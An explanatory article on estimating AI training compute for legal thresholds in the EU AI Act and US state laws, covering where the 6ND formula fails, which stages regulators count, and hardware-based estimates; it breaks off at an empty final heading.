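# Estimating the Compute Used to Train an AI Model When the Standard Formula Fails

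## What training compute is, and when the standard formula fails

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. It is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format computers use for decimals. Training the largest language models takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The similar abbreviation FLOP/s refers to speed, the number of these operations a chip performs per second.

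Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and a developer can calculate training compute before anyone has tested the finished model. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, calls training compute the best available proxy for capability before release, though an imperfect one, because better algorithms keep reducing the compute needed to reach the same capability. Most people who estimate training compute multiply six by the number of parameters in the model and by the number of tokens in its training data. This standard formula is accurate to within a few percent for some models and off by a factor of ten or more for others.

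### The thresholds in law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the European Commission and can use the notification to contest the presumption. Unless that challenge succeeds, the provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP. The Commission treats a model above this threshold as general-purpose if it can also generate language, or images or video from text. The test is only indicative. For example, a model that can only transcribe speech is not considered general-purpose, even at 10²⁴ FLOP. The guidelines do not bind providers, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them. Since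 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

California and New York set their compute thresholds ten times higher than the EU's main one. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model (a broadly trained, general model) whose training took more than 10²⁶ integer or floating-point operations. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definition. The governor signed the act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. California's definition may change, because the state's Department of Technology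 must recommend whether to update it by 1 January 2027 and every year after that.

The word "integer" in the state laws covers a developer who trains with whole-number arithmetic, a case that the EU's text, with its floating-point operations, leaves less clear. Precision makes no difference to the European count either way. The Commission wants every operation counted equally, whether the chip works with 32-bit numbers or 8-bit ones. (The laws also differ over which stages of development belong in the total.)

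### Where the six comes from

A language model is a network defined by numbers called parameters, most of which act as weights on the signals passing through it. Text enters the network as tokens, each a word or part of a word. The computer makes two passes through the network for every training token. The forward pass computes the model's prediction of the next token. The backward pass computes how much each parameter contributed to the error in that prediction, and therefore which way to adjust the parameter.

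A single layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights. Each output is a weighted sum of the inputs, so for each token the chip does one multiplication per weight and adds the result to a running total, which makes 2 million operations. The layer's other work adds about 2,000 more, few enough to ignore. The forward pass therefore takes 2 operations per parameter per token.

*Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, explains why the backward pass takes twice as many operations as the forward pass. Each layer calculates how the error changes with its weights and how the error changes with its inputs. The previous layer needs the second result for its own calculation. Each of the two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass takes 4 operations per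 parameter. The weights are updated only once per batch, so with large batches the update adds negligible compute per token.

Adding 2 and 4 gives the standard formula:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where C is training compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. People usually shorten it to 6ND.

The factor of 2 counts a multiplication and the addition after it as separate operations. Chips often carry out both as a single instruction, and some profilers (programs that count a model's operations) record the pair as one, so a provider who relies on such a tool reports half the true figure. Epoch AI counts two, which matches how chip makers usually state the speed of their hardware.

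The derivation assumes that each parameter does exactly one multiplication and one addition per token in the forward pass, and that a backward pass follows every forward pass. It also ignores arithmetic that does not involve parameters. The Commission therefore offers the formula with the factor of six only for "some dense large" language models, where "dense" means that every parameter is used for every token. The Commission's general method is to multiply the number of full passes by the number of operations in each.

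### A model that fits

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, is a dense model with 405 billion parameters. The standard formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for about 15.6 trillion training tokens. Erben and colleagues compare this with a detailed count that includes the extra computation for long texts and comes to 4.06 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The formula's estimate is only about 6% lower, even though roughly 5% of the training used texts of 131,000 tokens.

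A gap of that size hardly matters legally. The Commission accepts any method that, in the provider's best judgement, is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate, and both figures are about four times the EU's main threshold and well below the American one. Erben and colleagues recommend the simple formula as the default for each phase of training. The Commission uses it for six of the eight small models in its annex. One of these has 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, so the formula gives 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, just under the lower threshold.

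Llama 3.1 405B is a favourable case, though, because it is very large and dense, and Meta trained it mostly on texts of about 8,000 tokens. The figure can be much higher than 6% for a model that is smaller, sparse, or trained on longer texts.

### When the formula is wrong for the model

The most common problem with the formula today comes from mixture-of-experts models. Parts of these networks consist of many parallel blocks, called experts, and a small router sends each token to only a few of them. N must therefore count only the active parameters, those the model uses for a given token.

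DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, shows how much hangs on this. By DeepSeek's published figures it has 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active for each token, and its pre-training ran over 14.8 trillion tokens. The two possible calculations are:

- with total parameters: 6 × 671 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP
- with active parameters: 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

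The first answer is 18 times the second. It is six times the EU's systemic-risk threshold, while the second, correct answer is a third of the threshold. The Commission's guidelines offer the formula only for dense models and define its first input as the *total* number of parameters, which is fine for those models. A reader who copies the formula without the restriction can do the arithmetic correctly and still get the inflated figure.

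The same correction applies to a finer kind of sparsity. Some Nvidia chips can skip half the weights in a layer if the developer has set those weights to zero in a regular pattern. In that case, Erben and colleagues count only the other half.

6ND underestimates training compute when contexts are very long. A language model relates each token to the earlier tokens in its input through a mechanism called attention. This step multiplies the tokens' internal representations with one another rather than with parameters, so 6ND omits the compute it uses, which grows with the length of the text.

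Epoch AI's table of operations for common layers is enough to estimate the size. Take a standard transformer layer of width d, meaning that d numbers represent each token. With the usual proportions it has about 12d² parameters and so costs 24d² operations per token in the forward pass. Attention over a context of L tokens adds 4Ld. A language model looks only backwards, so a token meets on average half the context, and if the software skips the other half the addition shrinks to 2Ld. The extra work relative to the standard formula is then

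2Ld ÷ 24d² = L ÷ 12d

and the backward pass, which doubles both terms, leaves the ratio alone. For an illustrative width of 16,000, a context of 8,000 tokens adds about 4%. At 131,000 tokens the addition is 68%, and at a million tokens the attention costs more than five times as much as everything in 6ND. Narrower models do worse: at a width of 4,000, the 131,000-token context already adds 270%. What counts is the length of the texts in training, not the longest input that the finished model accepts. A provider who trains mostly on short texts and extends the context briefly at the end, as Meta did, stays close to the formula. Erben and colleagues advise a finer calculation if training comes to happen primarily on sequences of 100,000 tokens or more.

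The Commission's guidelines include a test for this problem, but it does not work as printed. A footnote treats a model as large enough for the formula if its number of parameters is well above one twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. Any model with a billion parameters passes, even with a context of a billion tokens. In the ratio above, the twelve multiplies the *width* of the model, so the footnote has probably put the parameter count where the width belongs. A provider that trains on long texts therefore cannot rely on this test to show that the formula applies.

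Some networks use the same parameters several times within one pass. Convolutional networks, long standard for images, slide small filters across the picture and apply the same weights at every position. Epoch AI describes a layer with 16 filters, each 5 by 5 by 5, that moves across a 400-by-400-pixel image in steps of two pixels. The filters hold 2,000 weights, and each weight is applied at 40,000 positions. One forward pass over one image therefore takes 160 million operations, while counting two operations per parameter would give only 4,000.

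Hand counts can also be wrong here. Epoch AI's worked example gives about 10¹² operations for this layer, 6,400 times too many, because it uses the image's dimensions where the formula in Epoch's table uses the filter's.

Looped language models, which send each token through the same block of layers several times, have the same property on a smaller scale. If a model has 10 billion parameters, and 8 billion of them are in a block that runs four times per token, it uses about as much compute per token as an ordinary model with 34 billion parameters. Using 6ND with N at 10 billion therefore understates its training compute by a factor of 3.4. Epoch AI's safer rule for a forward pass is to count two operations per *connection* rather than per parameter, since a reused weight makes a new connection each time.

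Some parameters, by contrast, are not used in arithmetic. A word-embedding table, for example, is a lookup table that turns each token into a list of numbers. It holds a small share of a very large model's parameters, but for a model near the lower EU threshold of 10²³ FLOP, it can determine whether the model crosses that threshold. One model in the Commission's annex has 600 million parameters and an estimated training compute of 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. If a quarter of those parameters were in a table that the model used only for lookup, the estimate would fall to just under 10²³.

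Frozen parameters are those a developer holds fixed while training the rest, for instance when adding image understanding to a finished language model. They still take part in the forward pass, and the error signal still has to travel back through them to reach the parameters being trained, but there is no need to compute how to change them. That saves 2 of the 6 operations, so Erben and colleagues count 4 per frozen parameter. If nine tenths of a model's parameters are frozen, the average is 4.2 and the standard formula overestimates compute by 43%. If the frozen layers come before all the layers being trained, the error signal doesn't have to pass through them, and only the 2 forward operations remain.

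When a model generates data during training, some forward passes have no matching backward pass. In reinforcement learning, the model produces text or actions, called rollouts, and the developer's software scores them and uses the scores to update the model. Producing a rollout takes only forward passes, at 2 operations per parameter per token, so a model that generates more than three tokens for each one it trains on uses more compute for generation than for updates. The formula misses all of the generation if D counts only the tokens used for updates. How much compute it misses depends on the method. Erben and colleagues calculate a small case, the preference tuning of Tülu 405B, a variant of the large Llama model. A fixed reference copy of the model also runs a forward pass on each training token, which raises the compute by a third, from 6ND to 8ND. But the whole step used only about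 150 million tokens and 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP, roughly a hundred-thousandth of the compute for the original training. At the other extreme, AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, needed many forward passes to evaluate a single position.

Erben and colleagues would also lower the coefficient for networks that replace multiplications with simpler operations. For BitNet, a design with one-bit weights, they suggest it could fall from 6 to 0.16. This seems hard to defend as a count of operations, because they get 0.16 by dividing 6 by the roughly 38-fold saving in energy per operation. Under the Commission's rule, all operations count equally, so an addition that uses less energy still counts as one operation. Dropping the multiplication from each multiply-and-add pair would at most halve the number of operations.

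### When an input is missing

In all the cases so far, 6ND still gives a plausible-looking result. If an input is missing, the formula gives either no result or one based on a guess.

The token count is the input most often missing, partly because it is easy to confuse with the size of the dataset. D is the number of tokens the model processed, including repeats. One of the Commission's examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters and a dataset of 61 billion tokens. The developer ran through the dataset 164 times, so D is about 10 trillion. A single pass would have used about 10²¹ FLOP, a hundredth of the EU's lower threshold, but the full training used 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP, which is above it. Estimating compute from a published dataset size therefore also requires the number of passes.

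A missing token count can sometimes be calculated from other reported figures. The 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, gives no total, but it reports 300,000 training steps on batches of 25,000 tokens. Epoch AI multiplies the two to get 7.5 billion tokens processed. For other models, a token count may not be meaningful. For an image generator with a billion parameters, the Commission starts from the 200,000 chip-hours on the model card instead of using the formula (a chip-hour is one AI chip allocated for one hour). It multiplies the chip-hours by the chip's peak speed and an assumed utilisation, the share of that speed that goes into useful work, to get about 10²³ FLOP.

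Access to the parameter and token counts depends on who is making the estimate. A provider that trained its model from scratch should have both somewhere, even if nobody added them up at the time. A company that builds on another firm's model may never have had the counts for the earlier training, though the Commission wants that training's compute included in the cumulative total. Outsiders usually have neither count for a closed model, because developers tend to treat architecture and dataset size as trade secrets.

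If the formula is wrong for the model, the provider needs a more detailed count of operations, based on the model's architecture and the data it processed. If an input is missing, refining the formula will not help, and the provider has to estimate compute from something else, usually the hardware. A provider can also use a hardware estimate to check whether the formula fits. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing 6ND with an estimate based on the chips used and the hours they ran, and turning to the detailed count when the two differ significantly.

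| Failure | Effect on 6ND | Records that can replace the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts model | Too high if N is the total (18 times for DeepSeek-V3) | Model configuration showing the active parameters per token |
| Very long contexts | Too low, by about L ÷ 12d | Text lengths in each training phase; number and width of layers |
| Convolutions or looped layers | Too low, by the number of reuses | Layer dimensions, input sizes and loop counts |
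| Frozen parameters | Too high, by up to 1.5 times, or 3 times if no error signal passes through them | List of the layers in training in each phase |
| Generation during training | Too low, with no fixed limit | Logs of generated tokens; chip-hours of the machines that generated them |
| Unknown token count | No figure | Training steps and batch sizes; otherwise chip-hours, chip type and utilisation |

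## Deciding which computation to count

Two people can estimate the training compute of the same model, make no mistakes, and still end up with one figure 50% above the other. In an example from *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the operator of a data centre declares a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the chips performed 1.5 × 10²⁵. The difference is recomputation. To save memory, developers discard intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. (The example is on the high side. If the chips repeat the whole forward pass once, the work rises from 6 operations per parameter and token to 8, which is a third more.)

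Whether either figure is wrong depends on what the total should contain, so a provider has to settle that before opening any records. Chip records show how much computation the chips did, but Erben and colleagues note that the records cannot show which technique the operations belonged to. Some evidence also disappears early. For example, a file of computer-generated training text contains the samples that survived filtering but no record of those the developer deleted. A provider who sees the totals first can also choose what to count so that the model stays under a threshold.

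### The Commission's boundary

The European Commission approved the content of its draft guidelines on 18 July 2025. It was to adopt them formally once they had been translated into every EU language, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025). All 24 language versions are on the Commission's download page, *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025). A provider should note which version it used, because the Commission can amend the text and expects its list of exclusions to change with the technology. Some rules had already changed before July. The AI Office's consultation draft, *Commission Guidelines to Clarify the Scope of the Obligations of Providers* (2025), proposed a threshold of 10²² FLOP for general-purpose models, a tenth of the final one, according to a comparison by the law firm Orrick,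 *EU Commission* (2025).

The annex to the guidelines defines training compute in two ways. For the lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP, only compute that directly contributes to parameter updates counts. For the systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider must use cumulative training compute, which includes more. If a developer uses 8 × 10²² FLOP for training and another 5 × 10²² to generate unpublished training text, the model seems to stay below the lower threshold, even though the total is 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP.

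The cumulative total is based on a recital (an explanatory passage) of the AI Act, which refers to methods intended to enhance the model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The European Commission generalizes this to all compute that contributed, or will contribute, to the model's capabilities. If the training data includes synthetic data that is not public, the provider counts the forward passes that produced it, including those for discarded samples, so a provider that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 counts all 100. If the provider merges several models' weights, or starts training from an existing model's weights, the compute used to train those weights counts too.

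The Commission lets providers leave out:

- the generation of synthetic data that is publicly accessible, since nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) and other purely diagnostic work
- research that helps only through what people learn from it, including failed experiments with synthetic data
- the training of "parent" models, from which the new model learns by distillation
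- the training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score outputs in reinforcement learning
- recomputation to save memory

The guidelines therefore count discarded samples but not failed experiments in generating samples. The Commission counts all 100 samples because the developer had to generate them to find the best 10. This reasoning suits filtering, but it applies less well when a developer tries five ways of generating data, keeps the output of one and learns something from the other four. The guidelines appear to exclude those four. A cautious provider would log their compute separately, so that it can add it if the Commission disagrees.

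### Three other boundaries

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, excludes two kinds of compute in its brief *Measuring Training Compute* (2024). It leaves out recomputation, because repeating operations to avoid storing their results doesn't make the model more capable, and it leaves out compute used on discarded versions of a model. If a developer combines separately trained models and then trains the result further, the brief treats the result as one model and counts the compute from the original models as well as the further training. It treats a chat model and a safety filter that only work side by side as two models.

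Erben and colleagues count a computation toward the total if it directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state.

Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count all the computation a developer uses upstream of the final system, even multiplications by zero if the chips carried them out. They would exclude open resources that the developer got for free and work done only to reduce risks to society.

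| Document | What counts | Main exclusions | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | All compute that contributes to capabilities | Diagnostics, human learning, training of teachers and reward models, recomputation | The AI Act ties the total to methods that enhance capabilities |
| Frontier Model Forum | Training of the final model and of any parts trained jointly | Recomputation, discarded branches | Operations that leave nothing in the model don't indicate its capability |
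| Erben and colleagues | Parameter updates and inputs that depend on the model's state | Reusable synthetic data, discarded branches, training of frozen teachers | A consistent test with little tracking |
| Casper and colleagues | Everything the developer spends upstream | Free open resources, work that only reduces risk | Developers can game a narrow count |

Two of the documents also let developers ignore small items. The Frontier Model Forum accepts approximations that together change the total by less than 5%. Erben and colleagues would excuse providers from tracking techniques that together use less than 20% of training compute, unless the regulator asks. That is generous near a threshold such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because a provider that tracks 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and omits almost a fifth of the true total has used about 1.1 × 10²⁵. The Commission allows a 30% error margin but has no exemption for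 small stages.

### Synthetic data

Erben and colleagues would exclude synthetic data that a developer could reuse to train other models. Such data remains useful after the training run, much like text written by people, and nobody measures the production of human text in FLOP. An auditor can hardly tell which model wrote a passage, or whether a model wrote it at all. Excluding the data would also avoid treating a company that generates its own data differently from one that buys it. These are decent practical reasons, but the AI Act's recital includes synthetic data generation, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. For the EU's systemic-risk threshold, a provider should follow the Commission and count it.

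Counting the compute used to generate synthetic data can change the total. A joint article by Epoch AI and policy writers at Google DeepMind reports that generating synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute budget, which the article calls a relatively extreme case. The data came from GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, so an exact count would require figures that OpenAI has not published. Casper and colleagues would let a developer estimate the compute behind such purchases from their price and the market value of compute. Epoch AI's estimates cover pre-training and post-training but exclude synthetic data, so a provider that follows the Commission's rules should expect its total to differ from Epoch's even if both are correct.

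Erben and colleagues do count the compute used to generate data if the data's value depends on the current state of the model. Their main case is AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10¹³ FLOP to search for each move and only 10¹¹ to train on it, so a count without the self-play would miss 99.8% of the compute. Rollouts in a language model's reinforcement learning meet the same test. The distinction is narrow, though. In preference tuning, Erben and colleagues treat answers written by an earlier copy of the model as reusable data, and count only the compute used to calculate the probabilities that this copy assigns to them.

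### Teachers and students

In distillation, a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a stronger "teacher", usually the probabilities it assigns to each possible next token. Distillation uses compute to train the teacher, run it to produce those outputs, and train the student. Erben and colleagues count the student's training. If the teacher is frozen, they also count the compute used to run it, but not to train it. They count the training of both models if the two learn from each other. The European Commission excludes the teacher's training and does not mention the compute used to run the teacher. Under the general rule, that compute probably belongs in the total, because the teacher's outputs contribute to the student's capabilities.

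DistilBERT, an early distilled language model, kept 97% of the capabilities of its teacher, the original BERT, and Epoch AI estimates that it took 3% as much compute to train. Counting the teacher's training would therefore multiply DistilBERT's total by about 34. Distillation is also common among leading developers. Meta, for example, trained the smaller Llama 4 models with the help of a larger one called Behemoth.

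Casper and colleagues call this the distillation loophole. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) also lists distillation among the techniques that could let developers raise a model's capabilities while staying under a compute threshold. Casper and colleagues give the example of DeepSeek-V3, whose widely quoted budget of $6 million leaves out the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that was one of its teachers. The example is not their strongest, because R1 was itself built on V3's base model, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning for the closely related R1-Zero took a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If R1's training was on that scale, counting it would add roughly 20% to V3's total. The loophole is much larger when the teacher is a separate and far bigger model.

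There are reasonable arguments for leaving the teacher out. One teacher can have many students, and including its training would count the same compute again for each of them. Erben and colleagues add that nobody has a reliable way to convert the student's improvement into a share of the teacher's compute. For carbon accounting, *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) similarly proposes attributing to the student the emissions from running the teacher but not from training it, just as a manufacturer that uses recycled aluminium does not take on the emissions of the original smelter. According to the proposal, an advantage of this rule is that it rewards distillation.

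The analogy is weaker for a capability threshold. Double counting distorts an emissions inventory because people add up the entries, whereas the AI Act's threshold applies to one model at a time. Rewarding distillation is also a strange aim for a law that uses compute to identify capable models, since distillation achieves that capability with less compute. Casper and colleagues cited the Commission's consultation draft in support of counting the teacher model's compute, but the final guidelines reversed the draft's position.

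The Commission's rules therefore treat reusing a model's weights very differently from distilling the model. Suppose a company owns a model that took 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If it uses that model's weights as the starting point for a new one, the new model's total starts at 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. If it distils the old model into a new student model, the total starts at zero and includes only the compute used to train the student and, probably, to run the teacher. The Commission can still designate the student as posing systemic risk on other grounds, but the provider's compute estimate would give it no reason to investigate.

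### Discarded branches and merged models

A discarded branch is a version of the model that the developer started to train and then dropped. The Frontier Model Forum leaves it out of the total because the final model does not explicitly contain any information from it. Erben and colleagues argue that such experiments advance the field in general more than they advance any one model. Casper and colleagues would count discarded branches, since developers could otherwise move much of their work outside the total.

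There is a good case for excluding small experiments that teach staff which settings work. The case for exclusion is weaker when a developer trains three full-size models at 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP each and releases the best. Casper and colleagues would count 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the other authors would count 6 × 10²⁴. The answer is less certain under the Commission's rules, which exclude compute that helps only through lessons learnt by humans. Picking the best of three finished models looks more like picking 10 samples from 100.

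If the developer merges the three models instead of choosing one, the compute of all three counts under the Commission's rules. Erben and colleagues agree for models that share a base, as long as the provider counts the base only once. When a developer combines existing models into a mixture-of-experts network, however, they would count only the model with the most compute. Ten models of 10²⁵ FLOP each would then count as 10²⁵ FLOP, compared with 10²⁶ under the Commission's rule. They argue that such a combination mostly draws on abilities the original models already had. They concede that a developer could hide compute this way and say regulators may need to add up the compute of all the models if that happens.

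Casper and colleagues' count is not always the highest. Under their approach, a developer who starts from another company's open-weight model could leave out the compute used to train that model, because the model was free. The Commission's rule on existing weights includes that compute. Separate rules decide whether someone who modifies a model becomes its provider. Casper and colleagues suggest that regulators could still count anything the developer itself released in roughly the previous six months, so that developers can't exempt their own work by publishing it first.

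They would also exempt fine-tuning that only teaches a model to refuse criminal requests, if the developer can justify this in an auditable report. Erben and colleagues advise against exemptions for safety training, because it is hard to separate from training that improves capabilities. The Commission counts all compute that directly contributes to parameter updates, whatever its purpose.

### An inventory for one model

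The table below applies the four sets of rules to an invented language model. The Commission's column is for the 10²⁵ threshold. For the 10²³ threshold, only pre-training, the merged branch, the two rounds of fine-tuning and the updates in reinforcement learning still clearly count. "Probably" marks an entry inferred from a document's general approach because the document has no specific rule for that stage.

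| Stage | European Commission | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on web text | In | In | In | In |
| Recomputation during pre-training | Out | Out | Probably out | In |
| Small trial runs, later abandoned | Out | Out | Out | In |
| Running a classifier to select web pages | Probably in | Unclear | Out | In |
| Generating unpublished textbook passages, including rejects | In | Unclear | Out | In |
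| Generation of a free public dataset by someone else | Out | Unclear | Out | Out |
| Training a separate in-house teacher | Out | Probably out | Out | In |
| Running the frozen teacher for the student | Probably in | Unclear | In | In |
| Training a second branch, merged in before fine-tuning | In | In | In (shared base once) | In |
| Fine-tuning on human-written answers | In | In | In | In |
| Fine-tuning only to refuse criminal requests | In | In | In | Out |
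| Training the reward model | Out | Probably out | Out | In |
| Generating rollouts | Probably in | Unclear | In | In |
| Scoring rollouts with the frozen reward model | Probably in | Unclear | In | In |
| Parameter updates in reinforcement learning | In | In | In | In |
| Capability tests on the finished model | Out | Unclear | Out | In |

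## Calculating from chips, hours and utilisation

Once a provider has decided which stages count, it can estimate the compute of any stage that ran on its own chips from hardware records alone. The European Commission gives the formula as

C = N × L × H × U

Here N is the number of chips (in the standard formula it was the number of parameters), L is the time they were in use in seconds, H is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP/s, and U is the utilisation, the average share of that peak the chips reached. One of the Commission's examples is a language model with a billion parameters and 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips. With a peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s and an assumed utilisation of 50%, the estimate is

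370,000 × 3,600 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5 ≈ 6.6 × 10²³ FLOP

The formula needs no adjustment for architecture, because looped layers, long contexts and searches through possible moves all take chip time. Erben and colleagues recommend it as the main method for regulators, partly for this reason and partly because chip records reveal fewer trade secrets than parameter and token counts. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page for its database of models, instead recommends an operation count when there is enough information for one, because a hardware estimate usually rests on an assumed utilisation. This concern applies less to providers, who can measure the utilisation that Epoch AI, working from outside, often has to guess.

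A provider that doesn't know its utilisation can still calculate an upper limit on its compute, because U can't exceed 100%. A million H100-hours allow at most 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic. To reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, a provider would need 2.8 million H100-hours at 100% utilisation, or about 7 million at 40%. Both figures halve if the chips use 8-bit arithmetic. The limit covers only the chips in the provider's records. If the provider bought synthetic data generated by another company's model, it needs a separate estimate of the compute used to generate that data.

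### Chips and hours

A cluster's scheduler, the software that assigns chips to jobs, records how many chips each job held and when the job started and ended. A provider that no longer has those records may be able to infer chip-hours from invoices or energy use.

A training job can use fewer chips than are installed. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the American AI company Reflection, describes racks of 72 chips, with 64 in each rack used for training. The other eight served as spares and ran less urgent work. Beam was pre-trained on 6,144 chips across 96 racks, which held 6,912 chips in total, so counting every chip in those racks would overestimate N by 12.5%.

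The hours are more ambiguous, since developers count them in different ways. The *Pythia* (2023) paper, on a suite of open language models for research, multiplies the time per training step by the number of steps and chips, which leaves out start-up, crashes and waiting. Its figure of 136,070 hours also covers only one model of each size. The developers trained two of each and then had to retrain them all, which brought the total to 544,280 hours. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) lists about 53,000 chip-hours by stage. For one long-context stage, it counts all the time the cluster was allocated, including start-up and recovery. The list leaves out retries, discarded runs and the chip time spent on translation. If the translations became unpublished training text, the Commission would want that chip time in the cumulative total.

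Any of these ways of counting is valid if the utilisation is averaged over the same hours. A figure measured while training ran smoothly is too high for hours that include crashes.

Clusters also change size during a run. The Commission's solution is to apply the formula to each period with a constant number of chips and add up the results. The table shows an invented run in three periods (a TFLOP/s is a trillion FLOP/s):

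| Period | Chips | Days | Peak speed of one chip | Utilisation | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of pre-training | 4,096 H100 | 20 | 989 TFLOP/s | 38% | 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Rest of pre-training | 8,192 H100 | 30 | 989 TFLOP/s | 35% | 7.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| Fine-tuning | 2,048 A100 | 10 | 312 TFLOP/s | 40% | 2.2 × 10²³ FLOP |
| Total | | 60 | | | 1.02 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The total is just above the EU threshold. An estimate based only on the size of the largest cluster and the total duration would be 1.47 × 10²⁵ FLOP at 35% utilisation, which is 44% too high.

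If chips of different types are used at the same time, the Commission tells providers to average their peak speeds, weighted by the number of chips of each type. That gives the right answer only if all the chips run for the same time and at the same utilisation. Calculating each type on its own line, as in the table, avoids the problem and takes hardly any extra work.

### Choosing the peak speed

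A chip's peak speed depends on the number format. Formats with fewer bits are less precise but faster. Erben and colleagues put the 8-bit peak at about twice the 16-bit one, so an H100 that reaches 989 TFLOP/s with 16-bit numbers reaches roughly 1,980 with 8-bit numbers.

Datasheets often list a second figure for sparse arithmetic, in which the chip skips half the weights. This figure is twice as high because it includes the skipped multiplications. For the H100, the sparse 16-bit figure is the same as the ordinary 8-bit one, and it's easy to copy the wrong number. The ordinary figure, usually labelled "dense", is the correct one for normal training.

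The undoubled peak speed is probably also correct for a developer who does train with this kind of sparsity. Erben and colleagues say to substitute the corresponding peak speed in that case. If they mean the doubled figure, this conflicts with their rule that only the non-zero weights count, because the chip skips half of the operations included in that figure.

Developers of older and smaller models often didn't report the number format. One example from Epoch AI is MedBERT, a medical language model trained for a week on a single V100 chip. Its developers reported neither the precision nor whether they used tensor cores, the parts of the chip built for multiplying matrices. Epoch AI reckons that this alone could change the estimate by a factor of four. Even "32-bit" can be misleading. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) lists a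 32-bit peak of 156 TFLOP/s for Nvidia's A100, but that is the chip's speed when its tensor cores use less precise arithmetic, and strict 32-bit arithmetic is slower.

DeepSeek-V3 shows how the choice of peak affects an estimate. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s: 2.664 million for pre-training, 119,000 for extending the context and 5,000 for post-training. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made to comply with export rules. It has slower connections between chips and slower 64-bit arithmetic (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, *Insights into DeepSeek-V3*, 2025). Neither difference affects the 16-bit and 8-bit peaks, so the H100's figures apply.

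At the 16-bit peak, 2.788 million hours allow at most 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The standard formula with active parameters gave 3.3 × 10²⁴, so the chips reached about 33% of their peak. At the 8-bit peak, the same hours allow twice as much, and the same training comes to about 17%. (The 14.8 trillion tokens in the formula belong to pre-training alone. With only the pre-training hours, the figures are 35% and 17%.)

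Both percentages describe the same run, and either gives the right compute when multiplied by the peak it was calculated from. Using the 8-bit peak with 33% doubles the answer to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and using the 16-bit peak with 17% halves it. The first mistake is easy to make because DeepSeek trained mostly in 8-bit, while most published utilisation figures come from 16-bit training. With the 8-bit peak and the 50% utilisation that the Commission assumes in its examples, the estimate would be 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is three times the operation count and just below the threshold for systemic risk.

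Strictly speaking, neither peak fits the run. *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025) describes how DeepSeek used 8-bit numbers for most of the large matrix multiplications but kept a higher precision for attention, the output layer and several smaller components. A provider that knows the split can calculate a combined peak by adding up the time for each part. If 90% of the operations were in 8-bit and 10% in 16-bit, for example, the combined peak of an H100 would be

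1 ÷ (0.9 ÷ 1,979 + 0.1 ÷ 989) ≈ 1,800 TFLOP/s

It is usually simpler to pick one peak throughput, state it, and measure utilisation against it. When jobs in different number formats share a chip, Erben and colleagues suggest using the peak for the smallest format, and accept that this may overestimate the total. If the utilisation figure comes from 16-bit training, the overestimate can reach a factor of two.

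### Model and hardware utilisation

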